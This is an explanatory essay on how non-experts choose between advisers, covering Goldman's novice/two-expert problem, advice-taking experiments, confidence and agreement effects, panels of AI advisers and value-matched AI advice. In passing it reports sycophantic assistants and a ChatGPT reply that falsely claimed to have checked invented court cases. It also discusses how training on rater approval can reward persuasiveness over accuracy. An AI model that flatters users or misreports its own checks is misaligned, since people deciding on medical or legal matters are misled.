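# How non-experts choose which AI assistant to trust, and what seeing the reasoning changes

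## The non-expert's problem when advisers know more

People often have to make decisions that depend on expert knowledge they lack, and they usually take advice from someone who knows more. Doctors, lawyers and accountants have long filled that role. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer typed questions in ordinary prose, now fill part of it. According to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), a paper from Google, millions of people use them as guides to the world around them. An adviser, human or AI, can be wrong, and the person who asked for help is badly placed to notice. Philosophers have written about this problem since Plato, and psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1990s.

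Suppose a man who takes a blood thinner is due to have a tooth out and asks two AI assistants what to do about the pills. One answer is to keep taking them, and the other is to stop two days before the extraction. Both answers run to several tidy paragraphs and discuss bleeding and clots. He doesn't know enough pharmacology to work out which is right, so he needs some other reason to believe one of them.

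### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, named this the novice/two-expert problem. The question is whether a novice can have good reason to trust one adviser over the other while remaining a novice. The novice either has no opinions in the field or does not trust them enough to use them to choose between the advisers. A scientist judging a colleague is better off, since she can compare the colleague's claims with her own. The novice also lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before he has to decide. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs in the field and the skill to apply them to new questions, so a reputation for expertise is not enough.

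Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a non-expert might use to decide which adviser to trust: the arguments the advisers give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the advisers' track records. A chat window provides much more of some of these than of others.

An AI assistant supplies plenty of arguments, but much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a person outside the field cannot check. For a man with a bad tooth, how fast a drug leaves the body is esoteric, while the date of his appointment is exoteric, meaning anyone can check it. He also cannot judge how strongly the expert's premises support the conclusion. Goldman therefore puts more hope in using arguments indirectly. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never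 manages to reply, the novice can take that as a sign, though not proof, that the first has greater expertise.

That inference requires the advisers to respond to each other, and two assistants in separate browser tabs don't. The man could paste each answer into the other window and ask for a rebuttal, which is roughly what experimenters arrange in a debate, where two advisers argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Otherwise, he has to judge mostly by their manner. Goldman counts quickness and smoothness as weak evidence of mastery and warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses have both. Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that fluency is even weaker evidence in chatbots. People tend to pick up the language of a field along with some knowledge of it, but chatbots are trained to produce text that reads like expert writing whether or not the content is right. Magnus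 also claims that a chatbot cannot be an authority at all because it has a model of discourse and none of the world. That stronger claim is open to dispute, and his examples for it come largely from 2023. The point about style doesn't depend on it, because it requires only that a wrong answer can read as well as a right one.

Suppose the man asks a third assistant, and it also tells him to keep taking the pills. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to work out what such agreement is worth. Each endorsement multiplies the odds that the advice is right by a ratio, which is the probability that the adviser would endorse it if it were right divided by the probability that the adviser would endorse it if it were wrong. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the ratio is 2, and a novice who began at even odds moves to 67%. A second, equally good adviser who reaches the same view independently doubles the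 odds again and brings the novice to 80%. An adviser who merely repeats the first, and would do so just as readily if the advice were wrong, multiplies the odds by 1, so the novice stays at 67% however many such repeaters he finds.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, grants that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he rejects Goldman's general principle because he thinks the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The cancellation follows by simple algebra if an adviser concurs equally often in both cases. It is harder to say what a novice may assume about real advisers. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing to the contrary may treat experts' opinions as independent, and Goldman replied that people who work in one field very often get their views from the same third party. His reply fits chatbots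 well, because their makers all train them on large parts of the internet. Magnus thinks that a person who consults several chatbots is little better off than one who consults a single chatbot.

AI assistants have almost no credentials for a non-expert to rely on. A patient can infer from a medical degree that established experts have examined the doctor and found her competent. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) follows the sociologists Collins and Evans, for whom becoming an expert takes outside recognition as well as personal accomplishment, and notes that AI systems go through no such process. Test results might substitute for credentials, but *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) claims that there is no credible, independent way to find out how well AI systems judge high-stakes questions, because companies would be grading their own work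 and academic benchmarks tend to measure narrow things. The paper also proposes a system to fill this gap, so it may overstate the gap's size. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can be a source of authority and trust without being an expert. Even so, someone has to establish which systems deserve that trust, and non-expert users can't do it themselves.

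The non-expert knows something about his advisers' interests, but this hardly helps him choose between AI assistants. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Such a gap is useful when only one adviser has a stake, but two commercial assistants both come from companies that want his business. An assistant may also show sycophancy, a tendency to produce what the user already believes or wants to hear, and then the distortion depends on how he phrased the question.

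Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice cannot judge a prediction of an eclipse in 2130 today, but anyone can see on the day whether it was right. Someone who makes many such predictions that keep coming true must know something the onlookers do not. Magnus describes two reasons this evidence is weaker for chatbots. Engineers keep altering them, so last year's successes may belong to a different system, and success on one topic is little evidence of success on the next. He found that the 2023 version of ChatGPT could give a fairly good account of a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and then a flatly wrong account of an obscure related thesis.

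People who never learn the right answers can still see how often an adviser agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) shows that, when the two decide independently, agreement rises linearly with the adviser's accuracy, with a slope that depends on the person's own accuracy. On questions with two options, someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90%-accurate adviser on 74% of them and with a 60%-accurate adviser on 56%. Someone who is guessing will agree with each adviser half the time, and so can't tell from agreement which is more accurate. People who give more weight to agreement on answers they feel sure of can identify an adviser who is more accurate than they are, but only if they tend to be more confident when they are right.

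*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman about any attempt to assess the advisers instead of the issue, and doubts that it will reliably lead a novice to a better-justified judgement. Finding out how people actually choose, and how often they choose well, requires experiments.

### Two designs for studying the choice

In a judge-adviser experiment, a person answers a question, receives advice, and then gives a final answer. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* traces the design to Sniezek and Buckley in 1995 and lists typical questions, such as the calories in a food, the date of a historical event, or the distance between two cities. Because the answers are numbers, the experimenter can measure how far the advice moved the person. The usual measure, weight of advice, divides the distance between the initial and final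 answers by the distance between the initial answer and the advice. Someone who dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1840, is advised 1870, and settles on 1849 has a weight of advice of 9/30, or 0.3. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* explains that the size of the shift measures trust through behaviour, and does so much more finely than asking people whether they trust the adviser.

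Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, report that people typically shift 20% to 30% of the way toward the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets and 17,296 people, reports larger shifts of 32% when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. People therefore respond to signs of expertise, but even an unpromising adviser moved them about a third of the way. Experience with an adviser seems to matter at least as much as a description. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger that paired people at random with a good or a poor adviser and told them the correct answer after each decision. The weight of advice, meaning the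 fraction of the way people moved toward it, was 0.52 for the good adviser and 0.26 for the poor one.

Some of the caution people show in these figures comes from the design of the experiments. Trouche and colleagues asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them their own answers beside those of other participants and let them revise. On one or two questions, the experimenters presented the person's own earlier answer as the advice and a different number as the person's own. People who didn't notice the switch still leaned towards the number labelled as theirs. Trouche and colleagues also cite work in which people who had formed no opinion beforehand took advice in a largely unbiased way. The man with the blood thinner never committed to an answer, so the usual weights probably understate how far an assistant would sway him.

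Researchers now use the same steps with AI advisers. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a two-way prediction and rated their confidence out of seven. They then read the prediction and explanation of one or several AIs in turn, and decided again. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) showed two AI recommendations to people making numerical forecasts. Their final forecasts fitted a mixture with a weight of 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on one AI and 0.28 on the other. On average they blended the numbers, which can be sensible when the numbers conflict but is impossible when the choice is between two options, such as taking a pill or not.

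A pairwise comparison comes closer to the non-expert's position. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, without answering first. The experimenter then counts how often each answer, or each AI system, wins. If the experimenter knows the correct answer, they can also measure how often raters picked it, and guessing would score 50%. The rater has to prefer one answer even when both are wrong, and a single choice doesn't show whether accuracy, length or tone decided it.

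### What "showing the reasoning" can mean

Either design can present an answer alone or with additional material. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of text that users might confuse. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) A reasoning trace is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. A summary is a condensed version of that trace, usually written by a different model. A post-hoc explanation is a justification written after the answer is fixed. Palod and colleagues had one model, DeepSeek V3, write these explanations for the answers of another, DeepSeek R1. A two-sided explanation argues both for and against the answer shown.

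Users of the big commercial assistants rarely see the raw reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers building on the Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw text. Developers can request a summary written by another model, but recent models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers models that do give developers the raw trace, but advises against showing it to end users because it may contain harmful content or instructions the developer meant to keep private. It recommends showing a summary instead, as in ChatGPT, where the summarizing model also filters out harmful material.

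A reasoning trace may help a model reach a better answer without giving the reader a true account of why it reached that answer. According to Anthropic, Claude uses its thinking to produce the final response, and this improves its performance on complex tasks. Palod and colleagues cite researchers who doubt that traces faithfully describe a model's internal computation, and others who found that traces can lead to correct answers without meaning anything to a reader. A summary of the trace is one step further from the computation, and a post-hoc explanation is not a record of the computation, though it may read like one.

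Sources differ from other displays because they point outside the model. Even a non-expert can check whether a cited document exists and contains the claim, but somebody has to do it. Magnus recalls that a judge fined two lawyers in 2023 for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and its reply falsely stated that it had checked.

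### Acceptance and discrimination

An experimenter can test whether a display helps by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers and asking them to judge each one. The acceptance rate is the share of answers they judge correct. Discrimination is how much more often they accept correct answers than incorrect ones. Overreliance means following an adviser when its answer is wrong, so the acceptance rate for wrong answers measures it. A display that informs people should raise discrimination, while one that only persuades them will raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike.

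The difference is easy to miss, as two invented displays show.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60% | 75% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 65% |
| Discrimination | 10 points | 10 points |
| Correct judgements if the AI is right half the time | 55% | 55% |
| Correct judgements if the AI is right 90% of the time | 59% | 71% |

A judgement is correct when someone accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. People using display A accept 60% of right answers and reject 50% of wrong ones, while people using display B accept 75% and reject 35%. If the AI is right half the time, both groups judge correctly 55% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, display A gives 59% correct judgements (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50) and display B gives 71% (0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 35). With either display, people accept right answers 10 percentage points more often than wrong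 ones, so display B's 12-point lead comes entirely from agreeing more often with an adviser that is mostly right. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 90%.

The twelve-point gain from display B is a real benefit to someone who only wants to be right as often as possible, but it isn't evidence that the display makes anyone a better judge. The gain disappears on questions hard enough that the AI gets half of them wrong. If the AI were right only 30% of the time, display B would do worse than display A, 47% against 53%. The totals also treat all mistakes alike. When a wrong answer about blood thinners would do far more harm than a needless call to the dentist, the row for wrong answers matters most. Palod and colleagues avoid mistaking a higher total for better judgment by giving each participant four right answers and four wrong ones, since every display would appear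 to work with a near-perfect AI.

Training can build the same confusion into AI systems, because developers use raters' choices as training signals. If acceptance were the reward, switching from display A to display B would raise it from 55% to 70% in the half-right case without changing the answers' accuracy, and training would favour whatever made display B persuasive. Developers and governments also expect people to oversee AI systems that know more than their overseers do, and methods meant to make this possible are called scalable oversight. Such an overseer is a novice in Goldman's sense, and with display B would accept 65 of every 100 wrong answers.

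## Expertise, agreement and confidence when two advisers disagree

In the simplest version of the choice, neither adviser shows credentials or gives reasons, and the non-expert has to work out from their answers alone which of them knows more. In *The Expert and The Charlatan*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2020) gave this task to 272 students at two English universities, using multiple-choice questions about economics.

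### An expert and a charlatan

To find questions on which specialists agree, the experimenters invited randomly chosen academics from leading European economics departments to answer a draft set. They kept the eleven questions on which at least 70% of the economists chose the same option. In one, apples cost £100 a kilo in an imaginary country, and the government adds a 24% tax. The economists' answer is that the price will be between £100 and £124 after the market adjusts, since sellers usually bear part of such a tax. In another, a government borrows £100 billion at 5% interest and pays back £5 billion a year. It will never clear the debt, because the payments cover only the interest.

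The researchers also ran a pilot with laypeople in Greece to learn how people without training tend to answer. On average, 63% picked the most popular option for a question. That option was 124 for the apples question and "it depends on the terms" for the loan question. The most popular option was right on six of the eleven questions.

Two computerised advisers then answered the same questions. The Expert had an 85% chance of giving the economists' answer to each question. The Charlatan always gave the popular answer from the Greek pilot, which was right 55% of the time. The students saw the advisers labelled only as Adviser X and Adviser M. They knew how accurate each type of adviser was, but not which was which.

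The experiment had three stages. In the first, students answered all eleven questions. After each one they saw what both advisers had said, but not the correct answer. In the second, they looked over a summary of all the answers and chose one adviser to answer the whole set for them. In the third, the chosen adviser answered the questions again, one at a time. After each question the students learned the correct answer and could switch advisers for the next. A correct answer paid 20p in the first stage, 80p in the second and 40p in the third. The Expert would earn a student about £7.50 in the second stage, and the Charlatan £4.80.

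Alysandratos and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. The 69 students in the first knew nothing about how the weaker adviser chose its answers, and for 31 of them the Expert was right 70% of the time instead of 85%. The 203 students in the second received a full explanation, with examples, a quiz and the 63% figure from the pilot. Seventy of those 203 played for points with no cash value.

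On their own, the students answered 47% of the questions correctly in the first version and 43% in the second. Only 15% chose the Expert in the first version, compared with 28% in the second, where they knew that the other adviser, the Charlatan, only repeated popular opinion. The difference is not statistically significant at the conventional level (p = 0.07), so telling people how the Charlatan worked may have helped a little or not at all.

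### When agreement counts against an adviser

It is reasonable to favour the adviser who agrees with you, even though doing so led most students in the first version to the wrong conclusion. Agreement is a sign of accuracy when people decide independently, and the students had no reason to doubt that the advisers had done so. Alysandratos and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out what such a student should conclude. If she gets 47% of the questions right, then each time her answer matches one adviser's and not the other's, the odds that the matching adviser is the Expert rise by a factor of about 1.8. If she has two more such matches with the Charlatan than with the Expert, she should be 76% sure that the Charlatan is the Expert.

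In the second version, students could not justify choosing the adviser who agreed with them more, because they knew that the Charlatan gave the answers that people like them tend to give. Such a student can expect to match the Charlatan on about 63% of questions but the Expert on only 43%, which is the chance that she and the Expert are both right (0.47 × 0.85) plus the chance that they make the same mistake (0.53 × 0.15 ÷ 3). Over eleven questions, she can expect about seven matches with the Charlatan and five with the Expert, so she should choose the adviser who agrees with her less. Each extra match in an adviser's lead divides the odds that this adviser is the Expert by about 2.3. A two-match lead therefore leaves a 16% chance that the adviser is the Expert, compared with 76% in the first version.

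This conclusion would not apply to a student who believed she got nearly everything right, since she should expect to agree with the Expert. Alysandratos and colleagues put the threshold at an accuracy of about 60%, but solving their inequality gives 72.5%, or eight correct answers out of eleven. The median student thought she had six right, about one more than she really had. She was overconfident, but not nearly enough to make the Charlatan a reasonable choice. Students' confidence in their chosen adviser also seems to have partly reflected confidence in themselves, since it rose with the number of questions they thought they had answered correctly but barely changed with the number they had actually answered correctly.

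### How far feedback helped

In the third stage, students moved slowly toward the Expert as evidence against the Charlatan accumulated. By the last question, 46% of students in the first version and 52% in the second had the Expert answering for them. In sessions where the Expert outscored the Charlatan, about 60% did, whereas Bayesian reasoning would have brought 90% to 100% of students to the Expert. Students were also much slower than the paper's Bayesian models, which predict that an average student would identify the Expert after three to five questions with feedback.

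A much simpler rule describes students' decisions better than the Bayesian models do. Under this rule, the student counts each adviser's correct answers, gives the one they picked in the second stage a head start of 0.6 of a question, and goes with whoever is ahead. With a small bonus for the latest answer, the rule matches 73% of decisions, or 84% if the head start varies by student, compared with 51% to 56% for the Bayesian models. Even a head start of less than one question matters, because it keeps students with their second-stage choice whenever the totals are level, and the totals separate slowly. On average, exactly one adviser is right on about five of the eleven questions, and on the rest the gap between them doesn't change.

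Stubbornness may not fully explain this. The feedback showed the correct answer and the current adviser's answer, so a student who wanted to judge the other adviser had to remember what it had said earlier. Even so, the students got far better feedback than non-experts usually do. The man with the blood thinner, for example, does not find out within a minute that he picked the wrong answer.

Over a third of the students were studying economics, so they were not typical of the public. The same team later repeated the task with the general population of England and Wales in a preregistered experiment. In this version, *‘Identify the Expert’*, the Expert was always right, and the rival adviser, now called the Populist, gave the popular answers from a pilot with the same population. Fewer than half of the participants chose the Expert.

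Fewer than half did so in two easier variants as well. In one, people learned how many questions they had answered correctly. This score nearly identifies an infallible Expert, who agrees with you on exactly the questions you got right. Someone who scored four should look for the adviser who shares four of her answers and be suspicious of one who shares seven. Knowing the score improved choices only marginally overall, with the largest improvement among people who shared more answers with the Populist.

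The other variant replaced the participant's answers and score with a stranger's, so nobody had to admit a mistake to pick the Expert. Participants chose no better than when they saw their own scores, which is evidence against wounded pride as the main cause. It doesn't rule out a preference for familiar answers, since participants had already answered the questions themselves and could still see which adviser agreed with them.

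Neither experiment labelled the advisers' expertise. The results show that people are bad at inferring who the expert is from the answers, and that they rely on whether an adviser agrees with them. The experiments did not test whether the Charlatan would still win against an adviser labelled "professor of economics". Labels do have an effect in judge-adviser experiments, where people move further towards an adviser described as high quality.

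### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

One judge-adviser experiment compared five possible reasons for following an expert's advice: trust in the adviser, the adviser's confidence, the adviser's accuracy, an existing relationship between the two, and power over the adviser's pay. People were more likely to end up with their adviser's answer if they trusted the adviser more or if the adviser was more confident. In a stepwise regression on all five factors, which adds predictors one at a time until the next contributes too little, only confidence remained a significant predictor. A known weakness of this method is that if two measures overlap, as they would if people trust confident advisers, it keeps one and discards the other. The result therefore doesn't show that trust is irrelevant, but it does suggest that confidence is a better predictor than accuracy of whose advice people take.

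The psychologists Price and Stone named this tendency to read confidence as knowledge the confidence heuristic. It works well as long as advisers are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Hayre, Konovalov and Froemer (2025) created those conditions in an experiment reported in *Adaptive attentional prioritisation of advice for decision making*. Thirty-five people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and rated their own confidence. They then saw two advisers' answers and confidence side by side, made a final choice, and found out whether that choice was correct. Some advisers were more confident overall than others, but each was more confident when correct than when wrong.

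Participants followed the more accurate adviser more often, so they had learned from the feedback. They also followed advisers who were more confident than usual, which the study had designed to be an informative signal. Eye-tracking showed that they looked longer at the confidence ratings when the dots were hard to read and the advisers disagreed, which is when the ratings were most useful.

Advisers who were generally more confident also swayed people. An adviser's usual level of confidence is a much poorer guide than a change in it, because some people (and some chatbots) sound certain about everything. A listener can only tell a change from the usual level after hearing the same adviser many times. Participants in this experiment had twenty rounds with each pair of advisers and feedback on every round, while someone who has just opened a second assistant has no history with it and no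 feedback on its answers.

Confidence can also hurt an adviser who is shown to be wrong. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, cite work by Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun, among others, in which errors do the most damage when people take them as a sign that the source misjudges its own knowledge. Unlike a hesitant adviser, a confident one who turns out to be wrong has given that sign. The penalty depends on somebody exposing the error, so in fields where non-experts rarely find out the right answer, a confident adviser can benefit from sounding sure without being penalized for mistakes.

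### Confident accusations from an AI

One recent experiment appears to show the opposite of the confidence heuristic. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether ten statements about events such as an operation or a car accident were true. Each statement came with a verdict from an invented AI lie detector, shown on a scale from a confident "lie" through an undecided middle to a confident "truth". Participants answered on a matching scale. The detector was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for others. The researchers analysed data from 373 people after excluding 120, most of whom had failed attention checks.

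Loconte and colleagues measured the distance between the person's mark and the AI's on a 100-point scale. When the AI called a statement a lie, people placed their marks on average 19 points closer to "truth" than the AI did, and when it called a statement true, they placed them 5 points closer to "lie". The distance grew as the AI became more confident, especially when it called a statement a lie. They conclude that people reject confident verdicts, the opposite of what they had predicted.

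The measure could produce much of that pattern by itself. Someone who ignores the AI and leaves every mark in the middle of the scale will be 5 points away from an AI that barely leans towards "lie" and 45 points away from one that is nearly certain. Participants also gave no answer before seeing the verdict, so we can't tell how far it moved them or in which direction. When Loconte and colleagues looked at the size of the gap regardless of direction, it did not grow with confidence for "truth" verdicts or for the more accurate detector. If people generally moved away from a confident AI, the gap should have grown in both cases.

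Even when the AI was confident that someone was lying, people were still reluctant to call that person a liar. Loconte and colleagues link this to the social cost of a false accusation and to truth-default theory, which holds that people assume honesty unless something gives them a strong reason for suspicion. When the AI was accurate, this reluctance made people's judgments worse than the AI's. On a standard measure of how well scores separate true statements from lies, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the accurate AI scored 0.90 on its own and the people it advised scored 0.76.

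For a choice between advisers, the experiment is most informative about cases where an adviser's confidence conflicts with what someone already believes. Most people start out thinking that a story about surgery is probably true. The AI gave no reasons, and its certainty was not enough to overturn that belief, even for people who had seen that the AI was usually right. In the experiment by Hayre and colleagues, people had no such prior belief about the dots.

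### An AI that corrects a human expert

Advisers can also contradict each other directly. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 157 people played students planning their courses with a human academic adviser. In half of the conditions, the planning went smoothly. In the rest, the student picked a course that broke the rules and the adviser missed it at first. Some participants then saw the adviser find the problem by consulting a rule book, some saw the adviser ask an AI assistant to check the plan, and some saw the AI intervene without being asked. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

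The slip cost the adviser a good deal. Where no AI was involved, ratings of the adviser's trustworthiness fell from 85 out of 100 to 64, and where the adviser had called in the AI they fell from 83 to 67. People also became less willing to use the adviser again:

| Who caught the error | Willingness to reuse the adviser, no error (out of 7) | After an error |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser, with a rule book | 6.4 | 4.4 |
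| The AI, at the adviser's request | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| The AI, uninvited | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The drop looks smaller when the AI intervened, but chance could produce the differences between the rows in a sample of this size. People who had watched the AI catch a mistake trusted it no more than people who had seen no mistake.

The corrections lowered participants' trust in the human expert without raising their trust in the AI, even though the AI was right. Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold the person in front of them responsible and treat the AI's contribution as a procedural check. They also point out that the AI was never wrong and never gave a confidence level, so participants had little to judge it by. Participants also never had to choose between conflicting advice from the expert and the AI, because the expert accepted each correction.

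In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues set up standing disagreements between two advisers. Participants screened X-ray images while receiving simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many ignored both. Among those who took advice, people who liked the automation better than the human came to rely on it more in the first half of the task, but in the second half neither liking nor trust predicted whom they followed. The experiment compared a human with a machine rather than an expert with a layperson, so it offers little evidence about the effect of rank. It does suggest that when two advisers conflict, people can end up disregarding both and relying on their own opinion.

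### Panels of AI advisers

Someone who gets conflicting advice can ask more assistants. The experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* gave 260 people a panel of one, three or five AI advisers for fifty predictions about income, reoffending or dating. Each adviser was a small statistical model that was right on exactly 70% of the cases, and a language model wrote its explanations. Decisions were slightly better with three advisers than with one on income (74% correct against 71%) and dating, but not on reoffending. With five advisers, decisions were not significantly better than with one on any task.

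People paid close attention to whether the panel agreed. The table shows how often people gave up their first answer when most of a three-member panel disagreed with it. The right-hand column shows overreliance most clearly, since it counts people who gave up a correct answer because of the panel.

| Task and panel | Switched when the panel's majority was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
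| Income, unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income, split two to one | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending, unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending, split | 31% | 25% |
| Dating, unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating, split | 37% | 35% |

Unanimity raised both columns by roughly the same amount, so people accepted more advice but got barely any better at telling good advice from bad. On reoffending and dating, they were if anything slightly more willing to follow a unanimous panel when it was wrong, though the averages rest on few cases per person and small gaps mean little. The experimenters also did not assign the agreement, which arose from the cases themselves. A profile that every model gets wrong probably misleads people too.

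Following a unanimous panel is still a sensible policy. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they are right 93% of the time when they all agree, while the majority is right only 70% of the time when they split two to one. These models all learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors must have overlapped, making their agreement weaker evidence than if they had erred independently. Participants could not tell how much weaker, which is the problem Goldman identified with experts who get their views from a common source.

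If advisers judged independently, a four-to-one majority should also count exactly as much as a unanimous three, because only the margin matters. But on the dating task, 63% of people switched to the answer of a unanimous three, while only 42% of those with five advisers switched to the answer of a majority of four. The groups were different people and the paper does not test this comparison, but the same gap appears on the other two tasks. A single dissenter seems to have more influence than the margin alone would justify. That could protect people when the majority is wrong, but it could equally give an unreliable dissenter too much influence. With a three-to-two split, people grew less confident and their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

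Another 88 people saw three-member panels with human faces, names and a conversational tone. They relied on the advice no more than the others did and made equally accurate decisions.

### Confident disagreement against expert agreement

Partial evidence suggests that people usually do not prefer an adviser who confidently contradicts them to an expert who agrees with them. None of these experiments varies confidence, agreement and expertise separately, and there may be no experiment that does.

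Agreement alone was enough to sway most of the students. With money at stake, between 72% and 85% of them chose an adviser who mostly echoed popular opinion over a far more accurate one. An expert who agrees also benefits from the expert label, which influences people too, while the confident adviser has only confidence. Confidence had its clearest effect in studies where people had little reason to care about their first answer and learned from feedback that confidence was a good sign. It persuaded people much less when the confident adviser contradicted something they already believed, as with the accusations of lying.

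This is a guess about typical cases, and it should fail in some. A person who barely holds her opinion gains little reassurance from hearing it repeated. An expert's title counts for much less if she has just seen the expert make a mistake. The number of advisers also matters. A unanimous panel of three changed the minds of more than half of the people who disagreed with it, and of more than four in five on income.

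The prediction is weaker for a different kind of agreement, in which an AI's answer matches a named expert's and the person has no opinion of their own. This would apply to the man with the blood thinner if his dentist told him to keep taking the pills, one assistant hesitantly agreed, and another firmly told him to stop. He has no view of his own, so he can't favour the adviser who shares it. The dentist's standing would probably decide his choice, given the effect of labels in other experiments and how firmly participants in the course-planning study kept their attention on the human adviser. No experiment here measured how much the other assistant's firm tone would weaken that influence. Without the dentist, he would have to rely mostly on tone and the number of advisers on each side, and the confident assistant would be much more likely to persuade him.

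The two kinds of agreement also differ as evidence. A dentist who reached her view before the assistant gave its own provides something close to an independent check. An adviser who agrees with the person asking may do so only because she revealed her opinion. Sycophantic assistants behave this way, and such agreement gives her no more evidence than the Charlatan's did. In a direct test, people would first commit to an answer. Experimenters would then vary the adviser's title, its tone and whether it agrees with them, each independently of the others and of whether the advice is right.

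## AI advisers that share a person's conclusion or their reasons

The students who picked the Charlatan had only the advisers' answers to compare with their own. An AI assistant usually gives reasons too, and a person can agree with its advice or its reasons without agreeing with both. This difference matters most in personal decisions, which may have no correct answer and depend a good deal on what the person cares about.

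*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on which of three AI advisers people would rather ask. The paper introduces them with the example of a parent who puts family first and asks whether to accept a promotion. The first adviser tells her to turn it down because her children need her at home, which fits both her likely decision and her reasons. The second also tells her to turn it down, but because that leaves her free for a bigger offer later, a reason that means little to her. The third tells her to take the job because the extra money will help her look after the children in the long run.

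### Building three advisers from one person's values

Park and colleagues recruited 121 people in the US and the UK through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants first completed a 21-item questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Each item describes a person, and participants rated how much that person was like them. The answers give a score for each of ten values, such as benevolence (care for people close to you), achievement (personal success) and security. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides.

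The researchers needed dilemmas in which two opposed values each clearly favour a different option. Of 200 everyday dilemmas from an existing benchmark, only 18 remained after two language models identified the values at stake. Further checks by a language model and human readers narrowed the pool, and the experiment used eight. In one, a person has to decide whether to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics, and in another, whether to leave a finance career for an art residency.

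The promotion is only an illustration, but one of the eight resembles it. Your best friend Maya has spent months planning her 30th birthday party and is anxious about it. You are burnt out and behind on a major presentation due on Monday. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote four replies, one for each combination of an option and a value. In summary, they argue as follows:

| | Argued from benevolence | Argued from achievement |
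|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Maya feels vulnerable about the day and has always supported you, so be there for her | Keeping a demanding schedule with composure shows competence and builds your reputation |
| Stay home and prepare | You would be too depleted to be warm or present, and the friendship needs care you can sustain | The presentation tests your competence, and rest and focus will protect the result |

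For someone who scores higher on benevolence than on achievement, Park and colleagues treat going to the party as the decision her values favour. The full-match adviser tells her to go for Maya's sake. The decision-only adviser also tells her to go, but for her reputation. The reasons-only adviser tells her to stay home for the sake of the friendship. She never sees the fourth reply, which tells her to stay home for her career. For someone who scores higher on achievement, the favoured decision is to stay home, and the replies change roles accordingly.

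Each adviser appeared as a coloured "AdvisorBot" and kept the same role in all eight dilemmas. Participants read the three replies side by side and chose the adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision.

### Which adviser people wanted to ask

Participants chose the reasons-only adviser 40% of the time, the full-match adviser 31% and the decision-only adviser 29%. The reasons-only adviser's lead over each of the others is statistically significant, but the gap between the other two is not. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an adviser that offers an alternative, as a devil's advocate does, so long as it argues from what they care about.

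A simpler explanation fits the figures just as well. The researchers used a questionnaire to infer which decision should appeal to each participant, but they describe no step at which participants said what they would do. Park and colleagues acknowledge that values only loosely predict decisions. Many people who care more about their friends than about success would still skip a party before an important Monday. Only one adviser, the reasons-only one, recommends what they would do, while two agree with someone who would go to the party, because the experiment left out the fourth reply.

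Suppose participants ignored the reasons and picked any adviser who recommended what they already wanted to do. If the questionnaire predicted that decision correctly 60% of the time, the reasons-only adviser would get 40% of the choices and the other two would get about 30% each. The observed shares were 40%, 31% and 29%.

Other results from the study are consistent with this reading. When two advisers recommended the same decision, matching a participant's reasons gave an adviser no detectable advantage. Participants may hardly have noticed the difference in reasons. In a check before the experiment, human readers rated how different the reasons were in pairs of replies that recommended the same option. The average rating was 3.0 on a scale from 1 (the same reason) to 5 (clearly different).

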